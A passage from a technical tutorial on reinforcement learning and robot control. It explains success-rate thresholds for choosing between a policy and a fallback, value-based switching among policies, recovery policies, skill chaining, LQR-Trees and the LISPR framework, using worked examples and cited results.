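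| Trials from random states | The same, and the starting states match those in use | 29 clean runs | The average |
| Bounds from another policy's data | The recorded policy's action probabilities are known | Often hundreds of thousands of recorded runs | The average over the recorded starts |
| Conformal prediction | New cases come from the same distribution as the old ones | Typically around 100 labelled runs | The average over new cases |
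| Disagreement between models | No assumption turns it into a bound | Training several models | A warning for a single state |
| Lyapunov or reachability proof | The equations and their error limits are right | An accurate model and a proof | Every state in a set |

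## How is the estimate used to choose what to run?

Whether to run a policy from a given state or use the fallback depends on how likely the policy is to succeed from there and on what a success, a failure and the fallback are worth. If several policies are available, we can also compare their values at each step to choose which one acts, and the combination can succeed where each policy alone would usually fail.

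### Deriving the threshold from the stakes

Suppose a success is worth 1, a failure costs $c$, and using the fallback is worth $f$. If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, running it is worth $p - c(1-p)$ on average. This is at least $f$ when

$$p \ge \frac{f + c}{1 + c}$$

If a failure loses nine times as much as a success gains, and the fallback is a safe stop worth 0, the threshold is 0.9. In the corridor, running "step left" from cell 7 would then be worth $0.5 - 4.5 = -4$, so the walker should stop instead.

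| Cost of a failure | Threshold if the fallback is worth 0 | Threshold if it is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.995 |

High stakes also make testing expensive. Showing a success rate of 0.9 with 95% confidence takes 29 clean runs, but showing 0.99 takes 299.

The value of the fallback can vary by state. Stopping may be harmless in a hallway but have a value of $-5$ on a level crossing. With $c = 9$, the threshold on the crossing is $(-5+9)/10 = 0.4$, so the robot should keep going if its chance of success is above 0.4, even if it is more likely to fail than succeed.

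If the fallback is a human or another policy that succeeds with probability $q$, and its failures are as bad as the original policy's, then $f = q - c(1-q)$. The threshold is then $q$, because $c$ cancels and we only have to compare the two success rates. If asking the human also carries a penalty $k$ each time, the threshold falls to $q - k/(1+c)$. For a human who succeeds 95% of the time, with $k = 0.5$ and $c = 9$, it is 0.9. Comparing success rates isn't enough if one kind of failure is worse than the other. For example, a robot that fails by knocking over a shelf needs a higher success rate than a human who fails by giving up.

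### Why caution helps and what it costs

The formula uses the true success rate, but we only have an estimate. If the threshold is $\tau$ and the true rate is $p$, wrongly running the policy or wrongly stopping loses $(1+c)\,|p-\tau|$. With $c = 9$ and $f = 0$, running a policy that always fails loses 9 compared with stopping, while not running a policy that always succeeds loses 1.

This asymmetry alone doesn't justify using a lower bound. If we knew the probability of each value of $p$, we could compare the average of $p$ with the threshold, because the value of running the policy is linear in $p$. But in a new state we rarely know those probabilities, and the estimate may be a pure extrapolation. Choosing states by their estimates also favours overestimated ones, like the roughly 38 states in the earlier example that passed a short test by chance although their true rate was 0.8. With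 $c = 9$, each run from one of those states is worth 1 less on average than stopping.

A lower confidence bound, obtained from repeated trials for instance, prevents most of these mistakes, but it also rejects some states where the policy is worth running. Where the policy's true success rate is 0.99, running it is worth 0.9, but it fails a test of 29 clean runs a quarter of the time. At a true rate of 0.95, running it is worth 0.5, and it fails the test 77% of the time. These wrong rejections lose an average of 0.23 and 0.39, respectively, for every later occasion on which the robot could have used the policy. If there will be thousands of such occasions, the benefit of a longer test soon outweighs the extra runs. A test of 46 runs that allows one failure raises the chance of accepting the 0.99 state from 75% to 92%, with the same protection against bad states.

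If an evaluator insists on a bound that holds without any assumptions, that bound is 0 for every untested state. The robot then uses the fallback in all of those states, so it never collects the data that could raise the bound.

Comparing two policies by their lower bounds favours the one with more tests. A policy with ten successes in ten runs has a lower bound of 0.74, while one with 800 successes in 1,000 runs has a lower bound of about 0.78. Choosing the well-tested policy is sensible when failures have serious consequences, but the less-tested one will never be chosen unless someone tests it further.

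### Switching to the policy with the highest value

So far we have chosen a policy once, at the start of a run, but we can also choose again at every step. If the reward is 1 for a success and $-c$ for a failure, then the value $V_i(s)$ of running policy $i$ from state $s$ already includes the stakes. One possible rule is to run the policy with the highest value in the current state for one step, then compare the values again.

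If the values are correct, this rule does at least as well from every state as the best single policy. To prove it, let $M(s)$ be the highest of the values $V_i(s)$, and let $k$ be the policy that has it. The rule takes $k$'s action, so

$$M(s) = V_k(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma V_k(s')\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma M(s')\big]$$

The inequality holds because $M(s')$ is at least as high as any single policy's value in $s'$. We can apply the same step to $M(s')$, then to the state after that, and so on. After $T$ steps,

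$$M(s) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T M(s_T)\Big]$$

With bounded values and $\gamma < 1$, the last term shrinks to 0 as $T$ grows. The right side then becomes the value of the switching rule, so that value is at least $M(s)$.

Switching can do much better than this minimum. Suppose a robot has to get through two doors, and failing at either one ends the run. Policy A always opens the first door and opens the second 60% of the time. Policy B opens the first door half the time and always opens the second. Alone, A succeeds 60% of the time and B succeeds 50% of the time. The switching rule starts with A, changes to B after the first door, and always succeeds.

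The rule can still miss the best combination. If A opened the second door only 40% of the time, its value at the start would be lower than B's. The rule would start with B and succeed half the time, even though starting with A and then switching would always work. This happens because A's value assumes that A will also try to open the second door.

One way to avoid this is to calculate the value of the best sequence of switches. Coros, Beaudoin and van de Panne did this for simulated walking figures in *Robust Task-based Control Policies for Physics-based Characters*. Starting from a set of trusted states, they simulated one footstep with every available controller, kept the resulting states that were close enough to a trusted one, and repeated the process from there. They then computed the value of each state, assuming the figure would choose the best controller at every later footstep.

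The resulting policy was more robust than the controllers it used, and nobody had to specify in advance where each controller would work. It also made use of controllers outside their normal conditions. For example, starting the forward-walking controller can quickly stop a figure that is walking backwards.

The proof needs more care for success probabilities, because without a discount the last term doesn't shrink. Suppose one policy goes from state X to state Y and then to the goal, and another goes from Y to X and then to the goal. Both always succeed from both states, so their success rates are tied. If the rule breaks the ties by choosing the first policy in X and the second in Y, the robot goes back and forth forever. Keeping the current policy in a tie prevents this. So does a small discount, because each policy then has the higher value in the state where it is one step from the goal.

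### How errors in the values limit the guarantee

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a version of this rule that chooses among actions. It needs an estimate $\tilde Q_i(s,a)$ of what happens if the robot takes action $a$ and then follows policy $i$. *Generalised policy improvement* takes the action with the highest estimate under any of the policies:

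$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \tilde Q_i(s,a)$$

This can include actions that none of the old policies would take in that state. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, the theorem guarantees that

$$Q_\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q_i(s,a) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The estimate can be too high by $\varepsilon$ for the chosen action and too low by $\varepsilon$ for a better one, so a single choice can lose up to $2\varepsilon$. If this happens at every step, the discounted losses add up to a penalty of $2\varepsilon(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = 2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

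With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the penalty is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing if values lie between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.005 is enough for this to happen.

Barreto and colleagues point out that the penalty is the same as for improving a single policy. However, $\varepsilon$ must be at least as large as the worst error for any policy, and with more policies the rule can select from more overestimates.

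They used the theorem for tasks in which the rewards change but the environment stays the same. For each old policy, the agent stores predictions called *successor features*, such as how many objects of each kind the policy will pick up, with later ones discounted. Multiplying each prediction by the new reward for that kind of object and adding the results gives the policy's value in the new task without any new runs. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) notes that the improvement theorem doesn't depend on successor features, so the values can come from any evaluation method.

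In one test, an agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones on its way through four rooms. The rewards for the three kinds of object changed every 20,000 steps, making 250 tasks in all. The agent's average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which did about twice as well as learning each task from scratch. The agent kept learning during each task, so the results reflect both good choices among old policies and further training. The test also didn't cover new regions of the state space, where the stored predictions might be wrong.

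### Improving a single policy

We can apply the same rule when there is only one policy. In each state, we look one step ahead and take the action with the highest value, assuming that the old policy chooses every action after that:

$$\pi'(s) \in \arg\max_a\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\pi(s')\Big]$$

With correct values, the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state, by the same argument as before.

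In the corridor, the old policy steps left from cell 7, which is worth 0.266. Entering the side cell d1 instead leads to a state worth 0.478, so that action is worth $0.9 \times 0.478 = 0.430$. The new policy therefore takes the detour. Its actions in the other cells stay the same, but the cells behind cell 7 benefit too:

| Cell | Success before | Success after | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
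| 7 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.266 | 0.430 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.239 | 0.387 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.215 | 0.349 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.194 | 0.314 |

The policy was designed for four cells and previously succeeded from eight. It now succeeds from all twelve because of the evaluation, without any further training.

The improvement depends on knowing the values of d1 and d2. Ordinary runs of "step left" never enter these cells, so we have to start runs there deliberately or get the values from a model. We also need to know that entering d1 is possible and where it leads. Instead of using a model, we could learn action values from recorded runs that took the detour, for example with fitted Q-evaluation.

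If nobody evaluates d1 and its value stays at a default of 0, the walker keeps crossing the bad floor. If d1 is a dead end but its estimated value is 0.478, looking ahead lowers the success rate at cell 7 from 0.5 to 0.

Smaller errors may do no harm. If the value of stepping left is correct, the walker takes the detour as long as the estimate for d1 is above 0.295, which is 0.183 below its true value. That error is much larger than the 0.05 that makes the general guarantee empty. The size of error the walker can tolerate depends on the gap between the values of the two actions, which is smaller in other cells. In cell 8, stepping left is worth 0.239 and stepping right is worth 0.194, so errors of just over 0.02 in each estimate could make the walker step the wrong way.

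A more accurate estimate can produce a worse policy. Suppose both action values in cell 7 are estimated 0.1 too low, at 0.330 for the detour and 0.166 for stepping left. The walker still chooses correctly. If the estimates are instead 0.345 and 0.351, each error is only 0.085, but the walker wrongly steps left. Bertsekas (2010), in *Approximate Policy Iteration*, warns that better value estimates may not lead to better policies in a given problem.

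We can also evaluate the new policy, improve it, and repeat, which is called *policy iteration*. With exact values and finitely many policies, this reaches the best possible policy after finitely many rounds. With approximate values, it can keep cycling among several poor policies. Bertsekas suggests this may explain the poor results of such methods on Tetris.

### Switching between a learned policy and an imitation

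The rule needs estimates for actions that may be rare in the data, so it makes sense to be more cautious about some actions than others. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana, 2025) does this with two policies trained on the same recorded data. One uses reinforcement learning (RL), which can improve on the recorded behaviour but may choose actions whose values it overestimates. The other imitates the recorded actions.

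Ten neural networks estimate the value of each action. At every step, the robot takes the RL action $a_{RL}$ if

$$Q_{\text{med}}(s,a_{RL}) - \lambda\,\sigma_Q(s,a_{RL}) \ge Q_{\text{med}}(s,a_{BC})$$

and the imitation policy's action $a_{BC}$ otherwise. Here $Q_{\text{med}}$ is the median of the ten estimates, $\sigma_Q$ is their standard deviation, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is larger if the recorded runs all had similar returns, because such data probably contain little variety. (In the mazes below, where the only reward comes at the goal, the method uses the variation in the length of the runs instead.)

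The table gives normalised scores for some of the simulated robots. Higher scores are better.

| Task and data | Imitation alone | RL alone | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, varied data | 23.5 | 87.9 | 86.9 |
| Walker2d, expert data | 108.2 | 26.7 | 105.4 |
| HalfCheetah, expert data | 92.6 | 75.5 | 94.7 |
| Hopper, expert data | 110.6 | 5.3 | 37.8 |
| Ant, medium maze | 0 | 8.3 | 63.3 |
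| Ant, large maze | 0 | 0 | 49.7 |

Switching often helped a great deal where RL alone did badly, and it reduced performance only slightly where RL alone already did well. The mazes are the most striking case because neither policy could reliably reach the goal alone. (The rows shown are for the "play" data in the medium maze and the "diverse" data in the large one.) A method that combines RL and imitation during training did better on average, though Neggatu and colleagues note that its settings were tuned for each type of maze.

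In Hopper with expert data, switching scored far below imitation alone. Neggatu and colleagues found that the very narrow data made the ten networks overconfident, so their agreement was misleading.

Switching can also do worse than imitation because the networks estimate the value of taking one action and then following the RL policy. The value of $a_{BC}$ is therefore the value of imitating for a single step, which can be very different from the value of imitating throughout. Even with perfect estimates, the rule would only guarantee a result at least as good as RL alone. Guaranteeing a result at least as good as imitation would require evaluating the imitation policy as well.

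### Choosing a skill from a language model's suggestions

A skill that is likely to succeed may not help with the task, so a robot choosing between skills needs to estimate both how useful each one is and how likely it is to work. SayCan, the system mentioned earlier whose value functions can be read as success probabilities, combines these two estimates. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) built it for a kitchen robot in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*. For an instruction such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?", a language model gives each skill a probability of being the right next step, and the skill's value function gives its chance of success from the current state. The robot runs the skill with the highest product of the two, adds it to the list of steps so far, and repeats until the chosen step is "done".

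Multiplying a skill's chance of success by the language model's probability makes sense if a failed skill makes no progress and a successful one makes progress with that probability. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3. No sponge is in view, so picking one up has a 0.1 chance of success, while finding one has a 0.9 chance. The products are 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

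Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions, first in the mock office kitchen where the robot had trained and then in the real kitchen. Human raters judged whether the chosen skills suited the instruction and whether the robot carried it out.

| Test | Right skills chosen | Instruction carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| Copy of the kitchen, language model only | 67% | – |
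| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% |

The value functions helped most on 11 instructions that tested whether the system considered the state of the robot and its surroundings when choosing skills. On these, the system chose the right skills 64% of the time with the value functions and 18% without them. Misjudging which skills would work still caused 35% of all errors.

Moving to the real kitchen hardly affected the choice of skills, but the robot carried out far fewer instructions. The same problem appeared when Ahn and colleagues added skills for using a drawer. The system chose the right skills for all 21 test instructions, but the robot completed only 33% of them. Because the rule has no threshold, the robot can run a skill that will probably fail, as long as every alternative has a lower product. Adding the threshold from the beginning of this section would let the robot ask for help instead.

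The success estimates also came from RL training, even when the robot ran a skill learned by imitation. The imitation skills had higher success rates, so the estimates could be wrong for the policy that ran. They could still rank the skills usefully, but applying a threshold would require estimates for the policy being run.

### Preventing rapid switching

Choosing a policy again at every step can undo earlier progress. Suppose a robot in the middle of a long hallway has one policy for reaching the exit at each end. Cell A is 10 steps from the left exit and 11 from the right. Cell B, the next cell to the right, is 11 steps from the left exit and 10 from the right. With a reward of 1 for getting out and a discount factor of 0.9, the policy for the nearer exit is worth 0.387 in either cell, and the other is worth 0.349.

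If the estimates in both cells are 0.365 for the nearer exit and 0.370 for the further one, the robot goes right from A and left from B, so it never gets out. This happens even though every estimate is within 0.022 of the true value and following either policy throughout would have succeeded.

The simplest remedy is to keep each choice for several steps. Each decision can lose at most $2\varepsilon$, so making fewer decisions lowers the maximum total loss. If the robot chooses every $h$ steps, its total loss compared with the best single policy is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma^h)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this bound falls from 1 to 0.15 when $h$ increases from 1 to 10. The walking figures that Coros and colleagues simulated similarly choose a controller only once per footstep.

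*On the Value of Myopic Behavior in Policy Reuse* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used this remedy while training a policy for a new task. Its method, SMEC, also has a set of old policies from other tasks. These may be useful for part of the new task even if they can't complete it, so SMEC evaluates them only over roughly the next $h$ steps, using a smaller discount factor, $\bar\gamma = \epsilon^{1/h}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small number. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $h = 50$, for example, $\bar\gamma$ is 0.912 and a reward 50 steps away counts for 1% of its full value.

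Every $h$ steps, SMEC compares these short-term values with the long-term value of the new policy and runs the policy with the highest value, after adding a bonus for policies it has seldom tried. If rewards are never negative, shortening the horizon can only lower an old policy's value. The comparison therefore favours the new policy as it improves, and SMEC gradually stops running the old ones. However, an old policy may collect rewards for 50 steps and then enter a dead end that is beyond the short horizon and so doesn't affect its short-term value.

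Xu and colleagues tested SMEC on 12 tasks for a simulated robot arm, with three old policies, and on three mazes for a simulated four-legged robot, with four old policies. They set $h$ to a tenth of an episode's length. SMEC learned faster than training from scratch in all 15 tasks, while some other methods using the same old policies did worse than training from scratch in several. Evaluating the old policies over the full horizon made the results worse. Changing $h$ had little effect unless it was very short, such as a fiftieth of an episode.

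SMEC sometimes chose a surprising old policy. In a task of pushing an object past a wall, it mostly used the policy for picking up and placing objects, which worked better there than the policy for pushing. These results concern the speed of learning, so they don't show that switching is safe in a robot that has finished training.

Holding a choice also prevents the robot from reacting if the chosen policy starts to fail. The robot can instead compare the estimates at every step and switch only if another policy's estimate is higher by more than a fixed margin. If no estimate is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$, a margin of $2\varepsilon$ guarantees that every switch is to a policy that is actually better in that state. Any loss compared with the best single policy then comes from the initial choice and is at most $2\varepsilon$. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$,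 the maximum loss is 0.1 instead of 1.

With a margin of 0.044, the robot in the hallway would start towards one exit and keep going. But $\varepsilon$ is hard to know. If the margin is too small, the loop can continue, and if it is too large, a bad policy keeps running.

Sometimes switching has a real cost, which also discourages needless changes. Changing the control policy of a set of traffic lights, for example, may cause temporary congestion. Ma, Yang and Szabó (2024), in *To Switch or Not to Switch?*, subtract this cost from the new policy's value to get its *net value*:

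$$V_N(s) = V_{\text{new}}(s) - C(\text{old},\text{new})$$

Earlier work mostly counted how often the policy changed, or in how many states. Ma and colleagues let the cost of a change depend on how different the two policies' actions are, so a small adjustment can have a lower cost than a complete change. They prove that the policy with the highest value may not have the highest net value, and that the best choice can depend on where the run starts.

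In the corridor, whether to change policies depends on the starting state. Suppose we measure value by the probability of success and subtract a penalty of 0.2 for changing from "step left" to the improved policy. From cell 7, the change raises the success rate by 0.5, for a net gain of 0.3. From cell 6, both policies always succeed, so the change results in a net loss of 0.2.

The method allows only one switch, at the start of an episode. If a robot can switch during a run, the decision to switch must also account for the penalty for switching back. With a penalty of 0.2 per switch, using another policy for a few steps and then returning to the old one is worthwhile only if it gains more than 0.4.

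## Can further policies be trained to lead back to where the first one works?

Looking one step ahead fixed cell 7 in the corridor because "step left" already succeeded from the side cell d1. Suppose instead that "step left" goes back from d1 to cell 7 and succeeds only from the next side cell, d2. Entering d1 is then worth less (0.215) than crossing the bad floor (0.266), so a walker that looks one step ahead keeps crossing. But d2 is only two steps from cell 7, so a new policy could learn to walk there and then hand control to "step left".

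A *recovery policy* is a policy that learns to reach another policy's competence region. It has less to learn than a policy for the whole task. The safe route from cell 10 to the goal has twelve steps, and the recovery policy only has to learn the first five. If every cell offers two actions, a learner that picks at random chooses five correct actions in a row once in 32 tries on average, and twelve in a row once in 4,096.

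We can also reuse our existing estimates of the old policy's success rate from the states in its competence region. If the old policy keeps control after the hand-over, the entry-point formula applies, and we only need to estimate where and how often the recovery policy enters the region.

### Juggling a ball past an obstacle

Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, connected controllers in this way on a real robot arm with a flat paddle. Someone threw a ping-pong ball into the workspace, and the robot had to bat it to a chosen place and bring it to rest on the paddle. A thin beam blocked the way. The paddle could pass under it and the ball over it, but neither could touch it, so the robot had to knock the ball across.

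The basic juggling controller hits the ball repeatedly until it settles into a steady bounce above a chosen point. This works only from some positions and speeds of the ball, which make up the controller's *domain* (its region of attraction, minus the states from which the ball would hit an obstacle or leave the workspace). Burridge and colleagues made more juggling controllers by choosing other points. They also added a controller that catches the ball by taking energy out of its bounce, and another that holds it on the paddle.

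In their terms, one controller *prepares* another if the first one's goal lies in the second's domain. They began with the controller that holds the ball at its final position, listed the controllers that prepare it, then the ones that prepare those, and so on. The finished list had 11 controllers. At every moment, the robot runs the highest controller on the list whose domain contains the ball's current state.

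The domain of the whole system is the union of the 11 domains, because the ball can reach the final goal from any state in that union. The active controller keeps the ball inside its own domain and moves it towards a goal that lies in the domain of a controller higher on the list. The ball eventually enters a higher domain, and that domain's controller takes over. After at most ten such switches, the top controller finishes the task. The robot follows no fixed plan, so if someone knocks the ball off course, it runs whichever controller fits the new state.

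This argument requires that the ball never leaves a domain while that domain's controller is active. Burridge and colleagues had no formula for how one bounce leads to the next, so they had to find such domains by experiment. They described the ball with four numbers, which gave its horizontal position and velocity at the top of its bounce, and wrote a simulator of the juggling. The simulator was slightly pessimistic. It failed from all but one of the starting states from which the real robot had failed.

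They then searched by hand for an ellipsoid that one simulated bounce maps into itself, so that a ball whose state starts inside it never leaves. The true domain was larger and had a complicated shape, but the robot had to check 330 times a second whether a state was in the domain, and a computer can do this quickly for an ellipsoid. The juggling works the same way in every direction around the robot's base, so they used rotated copies of the ellipsoid for the other juggling controllers.

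Three domains needed more guesswork. The domain for knocking the ball over the beam was based on where the real ball went, because the simulator was too inaccurate. The palming domain was based on tests with the robot, because the simulator could not handle palming at all. The catching domain was a cautious guess.

The table shows results from three sets of 60 trials. After the first set, Burridge and colleagues added backup controllers with larger domains that did not meet the requirement and made the catching domain smaller.

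| Throws and controllers | Ball brought to rest | Failed catches, ball saved | Failed catches, ball lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful throws, original controllers | 49 (82%) | 6 | 6 |
| Careful throws, with backups | 57 (95%) | 52 | 3 |
| Wild throws, with backups | 23 (38%) | 7 | 1 |

In the first set, the robot lost five balls at the beam and six between catching and palming, the two places where the domains were least certain.

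The backups helped by letting the robot recover from failed catches. In the first set, about 80% of attempts to catch the ball succeeded (49 of 61). In the second set, only about half did (57 of 112), partly because the ball left the smaller catching domain more easily. But the robot saved the ball after 52 of the 55 failed attempts and tried again, so it lost fewer balls overall.

In the third set, the arm often could not reach the ball in time because some balls landed about 0.17 seconds after entering the cameras' view. Of the 25 good throws that landed near the paddle, 23 succeeded. The domains described the state of the ball but not the position of the arm, so a ball could be inside a domain and still be out of reach.

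Small domains also make runs slower. In the first set, a successful run took 17.6 seconds on average, and the robot spent 9.8 of them waiting for the ball to enter the small set of states from which the robot could safely knock it over the beam.

### Learning the regions from trials

Burridge and colleagues designed their controllers and domains by hand. In *Skill Discovery in Continuous Reinforcement Learning Domains using Skill Chaining*, Konidaris and Barto describe an agent that learns both. It first learns an option that reaches the goal, and records where the option succeeds and fails. A classifier turns these records into an initiation set. The agent then learns a second option, whose goal is to enter that set, and continues backwards until the chain reaches the agent's usual starting point. If there are several starting points, the chain can branch into a tree.

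They tested this in Pinball, a simulated game in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles and into a hole. The ball bounces off the obstacles, and its state consists of its position and velocity. A new option was trained for ten episodes before the agent could use it. After that, if an option reached its goal within 250 steps, every state on the run became a positive example. Otherwise, only its starting state became a negative example.

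The next option's goal depends on this classifier, so Konidaris and Barto waited until it had almost stopped changing before using it. They also limited the initiation set to states close to a positive example, because the obstacles make success change abruptly and the classifier might otherwise include too many states.

Averaged over 100 runs, agents that built chains did significantly better after 50 episodes than agents without options, and by 250 episodes they found good solutions much more consistently. Agents given finished options from earlier training on the same task did well from the start, so the improvement came from the options themselves, not the process of learning them. However, these results measure total reward, not how often each hand-over succeeded. The agent could also skip an option and choose its own actions, which it did where an option's learned policy was poor.

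*Option Discovery Using Deep Skill Chaining* (Bagaria and Konidaris, 2020) extended the method to neural networks and continuous actions. The agent first draws an initiation set around the last part of several successful runs, then corrects it by running the option and recording the results. In five simulated tasks, it did better than two other methods for discovering skills and a learner without options.

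One of these tasks shows why an initiation set may need to depend on more than the agent's position. The agent had to fetch a key from one room and take it to a lock in another. The state included whether the agent had the key, and the learned initiation sets covered different parts of the rooms with and without it. If the agent has no key, an option for reaching the lock cannot complete the task, wherever the agent starts.

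After a fixed number of episodes, Bagaria and Konidaris freeze each option's initiation set so that the next option has a stable goal, but the policies keep learning. If a policy later improves, its frozen set is too small, and if it gets worse, the set includes states from which it now fails.

### Proving the regions from equations

If we have equations for how the system moves, we can replace the trials with proofs. *LQR-Trees* (Tedrake, 2009) starts with a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) that holds the system at the goal, and uses a Lyapunov function $V$ to prove that the regulator works from every state where $V$ is at most some number $\rho$. A computer searches for the largest $\rho$ for which the proof succeeds.

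The search uses a polynomial $h$ that is never negative. Suppose that everywhere except at the goal,

$$\dot V + h\,(\rho - V) < 0$$

Where $V \le \rho$, the term $h(\rho - V)$ is at least 0, so $\dot V$ must be negative there, which is what we need to prove. To show that a polynomial is never negative, the computer tries to write it as a sum of squares.

The cart from the earlier example has $\dot x = x^3 - x$ and $V = x^2$. With $h = 2x^2$, the left side becomes

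$$-2x^2(1-x^2) + 2x^2(\rho - x^2) = -2(1-\rho)x^2$$

This is negative for every $\rho$ below 1 unless $x = 0$. The policy therefore works whenever $|x| < 1$, as we found before.

Tedrake's algorithm then picks a random state outside the proven region and plans a path from there to a state it has already covered. Another LQR keeps the system close to this path. Working backwards from the end of the path, the algorithm computes a region around it, $V(x,t) \le \rho(t)$, whose size can change over time. At the edge of this region, $V$ must not grow faster than $\rho(t)$, so the system cannot leave. The end of the region must fit inside an already proven region, so the next controller can always take over. The algorithm repeats this process until new random states almost always fall inside the tree of regions.

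In a longer paper with the same main title, Tedrake, Manchester and colleagues (2009) also prove that, under mild assumptions, the tree eventually covers the states from which the goal can be reached. Every hand-over in the tree is certain to succeed, so a long chain is as reliable as a short one.

That certainty applies only to the equations. The proofs are exact if the equations are polynomials. For other systems, Tedrake replaces the equations with polynomial approximations and does not claim strict verification. In his tests on a pendulum and on a pole hinged on a cart, the estimated regions were conservative but close to the true ones.

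### Reusing a policy as a black box

LISPR, the framework that Graves and colleagues proposed for reusing old policies, works with any *source policy* that supplies an action for each state, whether it is a neural network, a classical controller or a simple rule. It needs no equations or access to the policy's internals. LISPR evaluates the source policy in the larger task without changing it, runs it where it does well, and trains a new policy for the rest.

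Let $G(s)$ be the expected discounted reward in the new task if the source policy acts from state $s$ onwards. Graves and colleagues call $G$ a success predictor, but it is an ordinary discounted value function, not a probability of success. The agent learns $G$ by temporal-difference learning, using the source policy's action in each next state, so it can also learn from steps the new policy took.

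The source policy's initiation set is

$$L = \{\,s : G(s) \ge \tau(s)\,\}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold that may differ between states. A *main policy* runs the source policy inside $L$ and the new policy everywhere else.

The new policy can be of two kinds. The *recovery option* acts outside $L$ and stops as soon as it enters. Its reward for a step to $s'$ is

$$r^R = \begin{cases} r + \gamma\,G(s') & \text{if } s' \in L\\ r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

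where $r$ is the task's own reward. The added term is what the source policy should earn after the hand-over, so the recovery option has a reason to enter $L$ at a good state instead of the nearest one. The *student option* instead learns to do the whole task from every state, using all the recorded steps, including those of the source policy.

The student option is simpler to train. The recovery option is useful if exploring inside the source policy's region would be dangerous or expensive, or if a certificate or licence requires people to use the source policy unchanged.

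### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems set the threshold $\tau$ to the value of the new policy, which is $V_R$ for a recovery option or $V_S$ for a student. The main policy then runs whichever policy has the higher value, like the switching rule from the previous section. Graves and colleagues state three results, all assuming that the values are correct.

Their optimality theorem holds that if the new policy is optimal, so is the main policy. For a student this is almost automatic, because an optimal student could do the whole task alone. For a recovery option it is less obvious, because $V_R$ depends on $L$ and $L$ depends on $V_R$. If the two are consistent with each other and the recovery option is the best possible, then

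$$V_R(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\max\big(G(s'),\,V_R(s')\big)\big]$$

The source policy's action is one of the available actions, so $V_R$ is at least as high as $G$ in every state. The inner maximum is therefore $V_R(s')$, so the equation becomes the Bellman equation for the best possible behaviour.

It also follows that the source policy eventually runs only in states where it is already optimal. A source policy that always docks the robot, but takes one step more than necessary, would eventually stop running. The theorem shows only that reusing the source policy does no harm once training has finished. Anyone who wants to keep using a trusted controller has to lower the threshold and accept a slightly worse result.

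By the lower-bound theorem, the main policy does at least as well from every state as either the source policy or the new policy alone. This follows from the proof for switching by value, and errors in the values weaken the bound in the same way.

The improvement theorem says that if the new policy gets better, or at least no worse, from every state, then so does the main policy. A small example contradicts this. There are two states, A and B, each reward ends the run, and there is no discount:

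| Policy | In A | In B |
|---|---|---|
| Source | moves to B | earns 0.5 |
| New policy before training | earns 0.4 | earns 1 |
| New policy after training | earns 0.6 | earns 1 |

Before the training, the source policy's value in A is 0.5, which is higher than 0.4, so the main policy runs it and moves to B. There the new policy takes over and earns 1. After the training, the new policy's value in A is 0.6, so the main policy runs it immediately and earns 0.6. The new policy has improved, but the main policy's value in A has fallen from 1 to 0.6. (It is still at least as good as either policy alone, so the lower bound holds.)

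The proof fails because of a lemma about an opposite main policy, which runs the source policy outside $L$ and the new policy inside it. According to the lemma, the values of the main policy and its opposite have the same sum as the values of the source policy and the new policy. But in state A before training, the first sum is $1 + 0.4 = 1.4$ and the second is $0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9$.

The problem is the same as with the two doors in the previous section. The source policy's value in A assumes that it will also act in B. A safer rule lets the new policy take over a state only if taking its next step and then following the current main policy is worth more than following the main policy throughout. In A, the values are 0.6 and 1, respectively, so the source policy keeps control. If the values are correct, this rule never makes the main policy worse.

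The values are inaccurate during training, and they change together. The recovery option's rewards depend on the current estimate of $G$ and on $L$, so rewards recorded earlier become outdated as the agent learns. Graves and colleagues suggest recalculating the rewards each time the agent uses them, but do not prove that the process converges.

Standard learning algorithms also tend to overestimate the new policy's value, which keeps the source policy from running. Graves and colleagues therefore used the main policy's estimated value as the threshold in most of their experiments with neural networks. They report that this worked surprisingly well, but the theorems don't cover it. In the example, this threshold would make the main policy alternate between the source policy and the new one. When the main policy's value in A is 1, the source policy's value of 0.5 is below the threshold, so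 the new policy takes over. The main policy's value in A then falls to 0.4, which puts the source policy above the threshold again, and the cycle repeats.

### Choosing a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold avoids these circular definitions, but with discounted values it also excludes safe states that are far from the goal, as in the corridor. Graves and colleagues illustrate LISPR with a grid of rooms, a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.9. A policy that always succeeds has a value of $0.99^{d-1}$ $d$ steps from the goal. This value is 0.904 at 11 steps and 0.895 at 12, so $L$ excludes every state more than 11 steps away, however reliable the policy is there.

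The agent would then train a recovery option for states that need no recovery.

### Tests of LISPR

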